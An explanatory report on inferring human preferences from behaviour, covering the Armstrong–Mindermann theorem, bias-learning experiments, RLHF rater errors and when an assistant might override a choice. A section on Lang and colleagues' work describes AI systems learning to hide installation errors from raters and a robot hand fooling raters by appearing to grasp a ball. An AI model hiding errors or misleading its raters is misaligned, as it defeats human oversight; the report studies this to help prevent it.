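Suppose somebody has food in front of them and can eat or stop. They eat whether they are hungry or full. Most people would say this person overeats, but the table gives four other pairs that produce the same policy.

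| Explanation | How the planner chooses | Rewards when hungry (eat, stop) | Rewards when full (eat, stop) | Best for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overeater | Best action when hungry, always eats when full | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Eat when hungry, stop when full |
| Indifferent | Always eats, whatever the rewards | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Rational | Always the best action | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Eat in both states |
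| Anti-rational | Always the worst action | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Stop in both states |
| Reversed overeater | Worst action when hungry, always eats when full | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Stop when hungry, eat when full |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, rational and anti-rational pairs degenerate. We can construct them from any policy without understanding the person. For the rational pair, we give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. The reversed overeater is the ordinary overeater with a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward.

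Every possible view about when a helper should take the plate away is supported by at least one of these pairs. A helper who always leaves the food there loses nothing if the person is the rational eater, but loses a total of 2 across the two states if the person is the anti-rational one. A helper who tosses a coin in each state loses a total of 1 on average in either case.

This illustrates the half-maximal regret bound, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues. The bound has a short proof when rewards can be anything between −1 and 1. Suppose the helper's policy earns V under some reward R, while the best policy earns V_max and the worst earns V_min. The helper's regret is V_max − V under R and V − V_min under −R. These add up to V_max − V_min, so at least one is at least half of that. If we choose the R that makes V_max − V_min largest, that difference is the largest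 possible regret, and the helper risks at least half of it. Behaviour can't rule out either R or −R, since both have compatible planners.

One reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, objected that this part was already in Everitt and colleagues' work, except that they left the corruption of the reward unrestricted and the paper left the planner unrestricted. The reviewer thought the main contribution was the argument about simplicity.

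### Why new environments need not help

The bandit equivalences are much milder because the bias has a fixed and plausible form, such as misreading one arm by 0.2. An observer who accepts this form can still recommend an arm that is far enough ahead of the others, which is impossible if the planner can be anything.

Behaviour in new environments doesn't settle the question either if the planner is unrestricted. In the earlier grid example, removing the treasure exposes the person's false belief only if they plan in the same way with and without the treasure. An unrestricted planner could make one kind of mistake when the treasure is there and another when it isn't. Formally, we can treat all the environments as parts of one big environment, and the theorem then applies to the person's policy across all of them.

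### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the thing in question. Their argument has three steps:

1. Given any compatible pair, a short program computes the policy by applying the planner to the reward. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
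2. Given the policy, a short program constructs each of the degenerate pairs.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair.

Suppose, for example, that the shortest program for a person's policy has 1,000,000 bits and each of these short programs adds 50. Every compatible pair then needs at least 999,950 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,050.

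These lengths depend on the programming language. Lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other, but this constant can be as large as we like. For example, a language could use the single character 0 to stand for the overeater pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to what they call reasonable languages, in which it takes little code to apply a planner, reverse a sign or construct a degenerate pair. To design a language that favours the right pair, we would already need to know which pair is right.

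Their other claim, which they offer as a conjecture, is that the pair most people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. A believable account of somebody's biases has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation and explain, for example, why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Whether an account is believable also depends on who is judging it. They cite Miller's finding that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and Slovic and Tversky's finding that some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. None of this information seems easy to extract from the policy.

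The conjecture matters because a degenerate pair that is almost as simple as the best pair can still be much less probable. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit. In the illustration, the degenerate pairs could be up to 100 bits longer than the best pair, and at 100 bits each would be about 10³⁰ times less probable. If human brains worked by applying a planner to a reward, the shortest program for the policy might contain the true pair, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they would have to contain it too. The NIPS reviewer of the submitted draft raised a related worry that, if the constant is large, an enormous number of pairs count as about equally simple, so it means little that the degenerate ones are among them.

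Physics has degenerate explanations too. A physicist could put the entire history of the universe into the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics, but physicists mostly use it to choose between theories that predict different results for experiments nobody has done yet. Here the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and wants to divide that policy into what the person wants and what they get wrong.

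Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish a pair from its reversal. Economists usually describe a decision as maximising a utility, and engineers often describe the same decision as minimising a cost. Neither description is clearly shorter. But a helper who mistakes the engineer's cost for a reward and tries to increase it will do as much harm as possible. One extra bit of information would rule this out, but it has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

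Excluding the degenerate pairs one by one doesn't work well. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three, but it still allows a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the rational pair in the other half. Counting a program's running time doesn't help either, because the indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the analysis of what behaviour can reveal stays largely the same when the learning algorithm favours some rewards over others, or when the observer has prior knowledge of the true reward.

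### Assuming that people plan the same way in different tasks

People routinely judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a preference or a mistake.

One candidate assumption is that a person has the same biases in similar tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who sees only this task might infer that the student likes finishing late. If the student also underestimates how long other tasks take, the same bias explains every case.

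The assumption isn't enough by itself. A student who enjoyed being late would also be late for everything, and that explanation is just as short. Shah and colleagues point out that the reversed pair also remains possible, because an agent can do its worst in every task as consistently as its best. They therefore also assume either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

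They tested both on simulated agents moving around a 14-by-14 grid, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents gave in to nearby temptations or went out of their way to avoid them, some planned only a few steps ahead, and some were overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them. Each type, along with an unbiased agent, had one version that always chose what looked best to it and one that chose noisily. A neural network learned the planner from 8,000 policies. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a helper would get by planning with the inferred rewards, averaged over all twelve agents.

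| What the method assumes | Reward obtained |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent is noisily optimal | 79.7% |
| Same planner everywhere, with known rewards for 7,000 of the tasks | 89.5% |
| Same planner everywhere, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Same planner everywhere, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the biases was better on average than assuming the wrong model, but the network was a poor planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed near-optimal behaviour, they recovered 98.1% of the reward from the optimal agent, against 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. The exact calculation also did better for all five noise-free biased agents, even though it ignored their biases. For the overconfident agent, it recovered 97.5%, against 82.1%. It did much worse for most of the noisy agents.

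Ignoring the biases probably worked so well because what the agents wanted was still easy to infer from their behaviour. Shah and colleagues suggest that if an agent eventually reaches the best square, an observer who assumes the agent is optimal can identify that square and send the helper there. An agent that permanently overrated a worse square would have been a harder test.

The method in the last row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's point. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it predicted the actions of all twelve agents better than any other method did. For the optimal agent it was right 72% of the time, while the others were right at most 64% of the time. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost no use to a helper. Presumably it had found planners and rewards that together fitted the behaviour, but the rewards weren't what the agents wanted. An observer who chose the method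 that best predicted behaviour in new mazes would have chosen the one with the least useful rewards.

Later work has done much better on the same test. The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* infers rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner, and it comes close to the maximum for every type of agent in Shah and colleagues' grids. In another experiment, it inferred rewards from the behaviour of a simulated robot arm that only reached towards where an object should go and never picked it up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards.

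This assumes that people behave the same way during training and afterwards, and that somebody knows what they wanted in the training tasks. In these experiments, the researchers knew the rewards because they set them. With real people, whoever labels the training data has to decide what was a preference and what was a mistake.

Even with perfect labels, the method can't separate agents that behave identically. With unlimited data, its estimate converges to the average of the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by how common each was in training. In the earlier bandit, arm A gives a reward of 0.6 and arm B gives 0.5. If half of the training agents overestimate B by 0.2 and the other half actually value it at 0.7, the method will value B at 0.6 for all of them. It will therefore rate the two arms as equally good, although A is better for the first half and B is better for the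 second.

### Assuming that people are close to rational

Another normative assumption is that people usually choose well, at least in simple tasks. If we assume the person in the eating example wants something and chooses well when hungry, we can rule out the indifferent, anti-rational and reversed pairs. The overeater and the rational eater remain, and they differ only in whether the person really wants to eat when full.

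An observer who looks for the most rational explanation will always conclude that the person is fully rational, because a rational agent with a suitable reward would choose every action the person took. The observer will therefore classify every bias as a preference unless the assumption of rationality comes with some limit on what people might want.

Allowing for random mistakes doesn't remove this problem. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites a proof that an observer who assumes noisy optimality is guaranteed to find the right policy only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. Even in this very simple task, the agent that misreads arm B plays the worse arm most of the time, so it fails this condition.

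Some researchers suggest that biases are the best use people can make of limited computing power, perhaps in the environments where humans evolved. If so, the observer would need to infer only the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this approach seems extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumes that people want roughly what evolution favoured.

### Looking inside the agent

Two agents with the same behaviour may still work differently inside. In *beyond algorithmic equivalence algorithmic noise*, Armstrong considers a person who hears a random number n and then offers ¾V + ¼n for an object, where V is the value they would otherwise give it. If V is 40 and n is 80, they offer 50. To find V, the person combines how much they need the object, how they feel on seeing it, and what similar objects are worth.

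The random number could enter this calculation in several places and lead to the same offer. Armstrong would call its effect a bias if it enters the part that estimates need or the part that compares similar objects, because the number has no bearing on either. If it enters the part that handles feelings, the person may actually enjoy naming a price close to a number they have just heard.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example with poker. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat her, but Bob is betting as if he had it. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that she is behind. These explanations give her exactly opposite rewards. Examining her algorithm could show which is right, by revealing whether she estimates her chances from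 the cards and calls when they are good, or estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad.

The same approach would distinguish the misreading agent from the fond one in the additive bandit example, if the observer could find where each agent stores the payoff.

To do this, the observer has to know what each part of the agent represents. Armstrong suggests working that out from what the part does on other occasions, for instance whether it always retrieves memories of similar objects. A commenter argued that if the parts differ in this way, varying the inputs would also expose the difference through behaviour. Armstrong replied that this may be true for an observer who can examine every possible situation, but that a real observer could still learn more from brain scans.

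Armstrong accepts that the original theorem still applies, with algorithms in place of planners. The observer must make the normative assumption that an influence is an error when it enters a part of the calculation where it is irrelevant. This assumption is easier to accept than one about what people want, but Armstrong finds it philosophically unsatisfying because the main argument for it is that it gives the right answer about anchoring.

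### Asking the agent

Armstrong next lets the agent model itself. Suppose a person predicts their own future offers and leaves the random number out of the prediction, or covers their ears whenever they know somebody is about to read one out. It then seems reasonable to call the number's influence a bias, because the person's model of their own values doesn't include it. In the eating example, the person might put the biscuits on a high shelf before dinner, or say afterwards that they wish they had stopped.

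Putting biscuits on shelves and expressing regret are still behaviour, so an unrestricted planner can explain them too. The rational eater might enjoy doing both. To treat these actions as evidence of a mistake, the observer has to assume that people's judgements of their own choices are better evidence of what they want than the choices themselves. That isn't always true, because somebody may say they ought to read more only because it sounds good, and be happy watching television.

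Armstrong and Mindermann add that people often fail to notice their own biases, and that what they say about their own values can change with the order of the questions. Someone who regrets eating the biscuits after dinner may defend the choice the next evening, and the observer would have to decide which judgement to believe.

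## What does the ambiguity cost a system that learns human values?

An assistant that can't tell a bias from a taste will sometimes repeat people's mistakes for them and sometimes take away things they like. In the earlier bandit, arm A yields 0.6 and arm B yields 0.5, but the person acts as if B yields 0.2 more, because they either misread it or enjoy it. If the assistant picks the wrong explanation, the person loses 0.1 per choice in either case.

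### When to override a choice

Let p be the probability that the shift is a bias. If the assistant picks A, the person gets 0.6 either way. If it picks B, they get 0.5 in the case of a bias and 0.7 in the case of a taste, which averages 0.7 − 0.2p. Picking A is therefore better when p is above 0.5. In general, if the arms pay μ_A and μ_B and the shift on B is b, the assistant should override the person's choice of B when

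p > (μ_B + b − μ_A)/b.

If the shift were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold would be 0.9. Overriding a taste would leave the person 0.9 worse off per choice, while going along with a bias would still leave them only 0.1 worse off. So the more strongly someone seems to like B, the surer the assistant should be before it treats the liking as a mistake.

The same reasoning applies if the 0.2 is partly misreading and partly taste. The assistant should override if its best estimate of the part due to taste is less than A's 0.1 advantage in payoff.

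Watching the person for longer doesn't change p, because both explanations predict the same choices. If p is 0.5, an assistant that knew which explanation was true could average 0.65 by picking A for people with the bias and B for people with the taste. Otherwise it averages 0.60 whichever arm it picks. Knowing the truth therefore adds 0.05 per choice, or 50 over a thousand choices. If p is 0.9, it adds only 0.01 per choice.

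The ambiguity doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict what people will do under the same conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a case where it does matter. Economists inferred Danish car buyers' preferences from their choices, then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most citizens better off. If buyers underestimate what they will spend on petrol, the calculation treats their mistake as a preference.

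According to the same survey, researchers fitted a model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips in what is probably the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. A driver who overestimates the traffic on a road avoids it just as a driver who dislikes the road does. If most drivers overestimate the traffic, collecting more trips won't reveal the mistake.

### Patience helps with a wrong prior

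An assistant that copies a person's latest choice loses little more than the person does. That loss is about 0.5 in total if the person starts with a weakly held wrong prior about B, but 100 over a thousand rounds if they permanently misread B.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee for copying to learners who face several situations. Their example is a film service whose user is still finding out which films they like. If the service always recommends what the user last chose in the same situation, its total loss is at most the user's own regret plus the number of situations. A service that distinguishes 50 situations, such as watching alone or with children, might therefore lose up to 50 more than the user does, but over many evenings this extra loss is small per film.

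Watching for longer doesn't help if the person never tries the better option, like the greedy agent that expected 0.5 from B, always played A for 0.6 and never found out that B yields 0.8. The assistant can suggest trying B three times. If the person avoided B because of a pessimistic prior, then with average luck and a prior weight of 5, their estimate rises to (5 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.8)/8, or about 0.61, and they stay with B. If they avoided B because they dislike playing it, which lowers its value to them by 0.3, they go back to A, having lost 0.1 per try. Three tries can therefore distinguish a pessimistic prior from a dislike, which watching alone could not. They wouldn't distinguish a misreading from a taste, because someone who misreads B would misread it on those three tries too.

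### Inferring wants and mistakes together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early attempt to infer preferences, false beliefs and biases at the same time. Its simulated people walk around a small town looking for somewhere to eat. Some have false beliefs about which places are open. Some discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. Such a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. They can therefore plan to wait for the larger sum and abandon the plan when the time comes.

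Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. Beth, who has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, takes a longer route to the cafe. An observer who assumes that mistakes are random would have to explain both walks as random error. Evans and colleagues instead compare many combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases, and give more weight to those that make the observed walk likely. In one test, the walker ate doughnuts two times out of three, and their method still gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe.

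If both kinds of error are equally bad, a restaurant app following the rule above would recommend the cafe to this person. But the 0.59 depends on how plausible the observer considered each combination beforehand, and it rises if the observer initially thinks it less likely that people choose at random.

A third possible explanation for Beth's walk is that she was heading to a noodle shop without knowing it had closed. The method can't rule this out from one walk, and it links a liking for noodles to a belief that the shop was open. Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain such walks, telling them that the walker knew the town and had earlier seemed to prefer the cafe. They mostly named temptation, as the method did. This agreement shows that the method makes the same assumptions people make about each other, but not that those assumptions are right, since the walks were hypothetical.

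Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people in *Human irrationality* because of the same difficulty. To check an inference about a real person's rewards, they would already need to know those rewards, which they could learn only by making assumptions about the person's biases.

One study compared a rational agent with eight kinds of irrational agent in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. When the observer knew the exact bias, seven of the eight kinds could reveal more about the reward than rational behaviour did. In a driving example, a rational driver behaves the same whether or not they care about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they care about speed and stays in lane if they don't, so an observer who knows the driver is short-sighted can tell whether they care about speed.

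The exception was what Chan and colleagues call prospect bias, in which the agent perceives every gain r as log(1 + r) and scales losses up or down by a fixed factor. They note that this is equivalent to solving the problem with a different reward, so it resembles the fixed misreadings in this report. A person with this bias still chooses as some rational agent would, which may be why the observer learns nothing extra from the bias.

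The observer did much worse when it treated an irrational agent as noisily rational. Its conclusions could then be less accurate than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. It did better than this when it knew the type of bias, even without knowing its strength. Anyone who learns from people's choices therefore has good reason to model their biases, but has to find out from another source what those biases are.

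### How wrong can the model of the person be?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how quickly error in the inferred reward grows with error in the model of a person. They measured the model's error by KL divergence, which is zero if the model gives every action the right probability.

In the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward. The proof uses a person whose behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions the observer happened to see, which is unlikely in practice. But if the log-probability of each action is a sufficiently curved, single-peaked function of the reward, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the KL divergence.

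We can test this bound on the bandit. Suppose the person is noisily optimal, choosing B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much better B seems than A. The person misreads B as 0.1 better than A, so they choose it 52.5% of the time. A model that leaves out the bias predicts 47.5%. The KL divergence is 0.005 and the constant here is about 8, so the squared reward error should be at most about 0.04. The observer will infer that B is worth 0.7 instead of 0.5, which is a squared error of 0.04.

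So the bound holds and is nearly exact, but a model error of 0.005 can still reverse which arm looks better. The observer also can't measure this error from the choices, because a model without the bias fits them perfectly once it puts B's value at 0.7. Hong and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of whether the reward is identifiable.

Hong and colleagues also tested ten people on a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. Many crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, because they didn't allow for gravity. An observer who assumes skilled play will tend to infer that the pad is closer to the crash than it really is. The researchers had placed the pad themselves, so they could measure the error in its inferred position. That error shrank as they moved their model from skilled play towards the way these people actually played.

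Later work has relaxed the requirement for an exact model. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows for a person who is slightly mistaken about the task, and treats them as acting on a slightly different reward in every environment. An agent that optimizes the learned reward then does about as well in new environments as the person would. That is a reasonable standard for a robot that copies a skilled worker, but in the bandit the agent would lose 0.1 per choice, just as the person who misreads B does.

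*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tries to do better than the person's first attempt. People who demonstrate a task may neglect some of the things they care about, so the robot asks for more demonstrations aimed at those. The method assumes that the person's reward stays the same but their attention differs between the first demonstrations and the requested ones. If somebody carries a cup over a laptop at first and around it when asked for another demonstration, the method can conclude that they always cared about the laptop. The assumption is plausible here, but the choices alone don't support that conclusion, because the person might instead have changed their mind or be trying to please the robot.

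### Raters who misjudge what they see

Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two outputs and pick the one they prefer. A reward model learns scores that predict their picks, and further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The standard assumption is again that people are noisily optimal.

Suppose output A is worth 0.6 and output B is worth 0.5, but raters overlook an error in B and value it at 0.7. If β, which measures how consistent their choices are, is 10, they pick B 73% of the time, whereas accurate raters would pick it 27%. The reward model will score B 0.1 above A. It would learn the same scores from raters who noticed the error and still valued B at 0.7. Hiring more raters won't help if they overlook the same error.

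Training can then exaggerate the mistake. The usual objective multiplies each output's original probability by e^(R/τ). A smaller τ lets training change the model more. If A and B were equally likely at first and τ is 0.02, B becomes about 148 times as likely as A. The trained model would produce B more than 99% of the time, although raters picked it only 73% of the time.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns of this kind of amplification when raters' working conditions affect their judgements. It presents such effects as plausible and testable but does not measure them. One test would be to have the same people judge the same pairs under different conditions, such as early and late in a shift. A difference would show that the labels reflect more than stable preferences, but the test would miss mistakes that people make under all the conditions compared.

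Another proposal, from *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), is to estimate how rational a rater was likely to be on each comparison and weight the comparison accordingly. Suppose half the comparisons come from raters who overlook the error in B and half from raters who notice it. With equal weights, B wins 50% of the time and the outputs look equally good. If the first group gets a fifth as much weight as the second, B's share falls to about 35%, and the reward model correctly puts A ahead, by about 0.06. But if every rater overlooks the error, giving them all the same lower weight leaves B's share at 73%.

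### Crediting feedback to what the rater believed

If we knew what a rater believed had happened, we could treat their feedback as a judgement of that instead of what actually happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what an AI system does. In one example, the system installs software and the rater reads a log, from which the system can hide error messages. If an installation fails and the system hides the errors, the log doesn't mention the package, and the rater may think the system never tried to install it. Training on this rater's feedback teaches the system to hide errors.

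More suspicious raters would prevent this, but they create another problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. A suspicious rater assumes that the system skipped it, so training favours long logs that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that if one policy looks best to the rater but another, which looks worse, is actually best, then the rater must overestimate the first policy more than the best one, or the first policy must sacrifice real value to stop the rater from underestimating it, or both.

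Lang and colleagues then gave the learning method the simulated rater's exact beliefs. With these, it found the best policy in three of four small test cases, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case didn't determine the reward.

A package that installs successfully leaves the same log whether or not the system was hiding errors. Suppose a rater who sees this log considers both possibilities equally likely and gives it a score of 4. An honest success and a success with hidden errors could be worth 4 each, or 8 and 0, or 0 and 8. The rater would give the same feedback for all three pairs because each averages to 4, but under the third pair the system should hide errors. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no such ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred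 values.

Nobody could write down a real rater's beliefs about everything a complex system might have done, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes beliefs in terms of a few features that the rater cares about. It uses a real case from 2017, in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people approved because it looked like a grasp.

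Suppose a rater cares about whether a robot hand is near a ball and whether it grasps the ball. They score a misleading video at 1.0 because they believe they see both. They score another video at 0.2, correctly believing that the hand is only near the ball. If we know what the rater believed, we can infer that being near is worth 0.2 and grasping is worth 0.8, so the misleading video, in which the hand is only near the ball, deserves 0.2. If every video made the rater believe in both features, we would learn only that their values add up to 1.0.

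Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The feedback determines the value of everything the system could do if adding and subtracting multiples of the rater's beliefs about what they saw can reproduce the true features of each possible behaviour. These beliefs can be wrong, as long as they are varied enough and we know what they are.

Learning what a rater believes is the hard part. Lang and Forré point out that we can always describe a rater as having a single feature, "goodness", which the rater believes is present to some degree in whatever they see. This description fits any feedback, but we could use it only if we already knew how good everything really is. Lang and Forré suggest finding more useful features inside large AI models, which would only need to be rich enough to represent the rater's own features. Lang and Forré haven't tested this in experiments.

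### Asking, informing and testing

An assistant helping the person who keeps choosing B has better options than guessing. The table gives the average value per choice for different probabilities that the person is biased.

| What the assistant does | 10% bias | 50% bias | 90% bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person to play B | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.520 |
| Plays A for them | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
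| Asks why, and follows an answer that is right 80% of the time | 0.670 | 0.630 | 0.590 |
| Tells them what B pays, and everyone with the bias switches | 0.690 | 0.650 | 0.610 |
| Tells them what B pays, and half of those with the bias switch | 0.685 | 0.625 | 0.565 |

Asking is most useful when the assistant is unsure. In the outer columns, following an answer that is wrong one time in five does slightly worse than using the better of the first two rows, so the assistant should ignore such an answer. A question about facts, such as how much B paid last time, may get more reliable answers than a question about motives.

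Unlike the other methods, telling people what they would get from B doesn't require the assistant to decide whether they have a bias. People who misread B can switch, while those who like it can stay. If everyone with the bias believes the information, the result is as good as if the assistant knew who had the bias. But some people may switch only because they think the assistant wants them to. If the bias and the taste are equally likely, informing people still does more good than harm as long as those with the bias are more likely to switch than those with the taste.

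In RLHF, the equivalent is to show raters more. For the robot hand, a second camera might have been enough. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing cheap judgements based on partial information with expensive ones based on everything the system did. They also suggest letting raters question the system, though a system that has learned to hide errors may not answer truthfully.

If the person agrees, an assistant could also test them with a practice game whose rewards are known. Unlike the forced-failure test, this can distinguish a fixed misreading from a taste, provided that people misread both games in the same way. If the person plays 100 practice rounds and loses 0.1 in each, the total loss is 10. It takes 200 later choices to make up for that loss at a p of 0.5, and 1,000 at 0.9. The test isn't worth running for a choice that somebody makes twice a year.

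If none of this is possible, the assistant can stay uncertain and divide its choices between A and B. When the two explanations are equally likely, this doesn't improve the expected result, but an equal split limits the average loss to 0.05 per choice whichever explanation is true. The person also continues to experience both arms, so they can still learn or object.

### Should an assistant correct people at all?

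In the last column of the table, playing A for the person beats informing them if half of those with the bias don't listen. This argument for overriding people who are probably mistaken depends on the 90% probability, which can't be inferred from their choices. It has to come from somebody's normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

Those assumptions are likely to make an assistant find too much bias. It can usually measure only part of what people care about, so when they act on the rest, they will appear to misjudge the part it measures. For example, someone may shop at a more expensive supermarket because they like talking to the cashier. An assistant that records only prices and travel times will infer that they are bad at comparing prices.

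The calculation also assumes that people don't mind who makes the choice. Suppose that losing the choice lowers a person's reward by 0.05 each time. Overriding then gives them 0.55, and the threshold for p rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the reduction is 0.1 or more, the assistant should never override them in this example, even if it is certain that they are wrong, though it could still tell them so.

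Overriding the person also destroys evidence, because once the assistant always plays A, the person no longer makes the choices that might have revealed the assistant's mistake. It also stops a person with a wrong prior from discovering the truth by playing B. An assistant with a million users will make the same mistake about everyone who shares a taste, whereas people left to themselves make different mistakes. The company behind the assistant may earn more when people play A, which would give the company a reason to call a liking for B a bias.

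An assistant that treats every choice as what the person wants can also do harm. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A system that learns only from what this person buys will predict their purchases well and keep recommending cigarettes. It has to recommend something, so it can't stay neutral about whether the person wants to smoke.

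As a compromise, the assistant could correct only the choices that people have tried to correct themselves. If Beth took the longer route to avoid the doughnuts, rather than to reach the noodle shop, an assistant that suggests that route again is following her own plan. Alice made no such plan, so an assistant that steers her past the doughnut shop is guessing that she would approve. It could ask her before she sets out.
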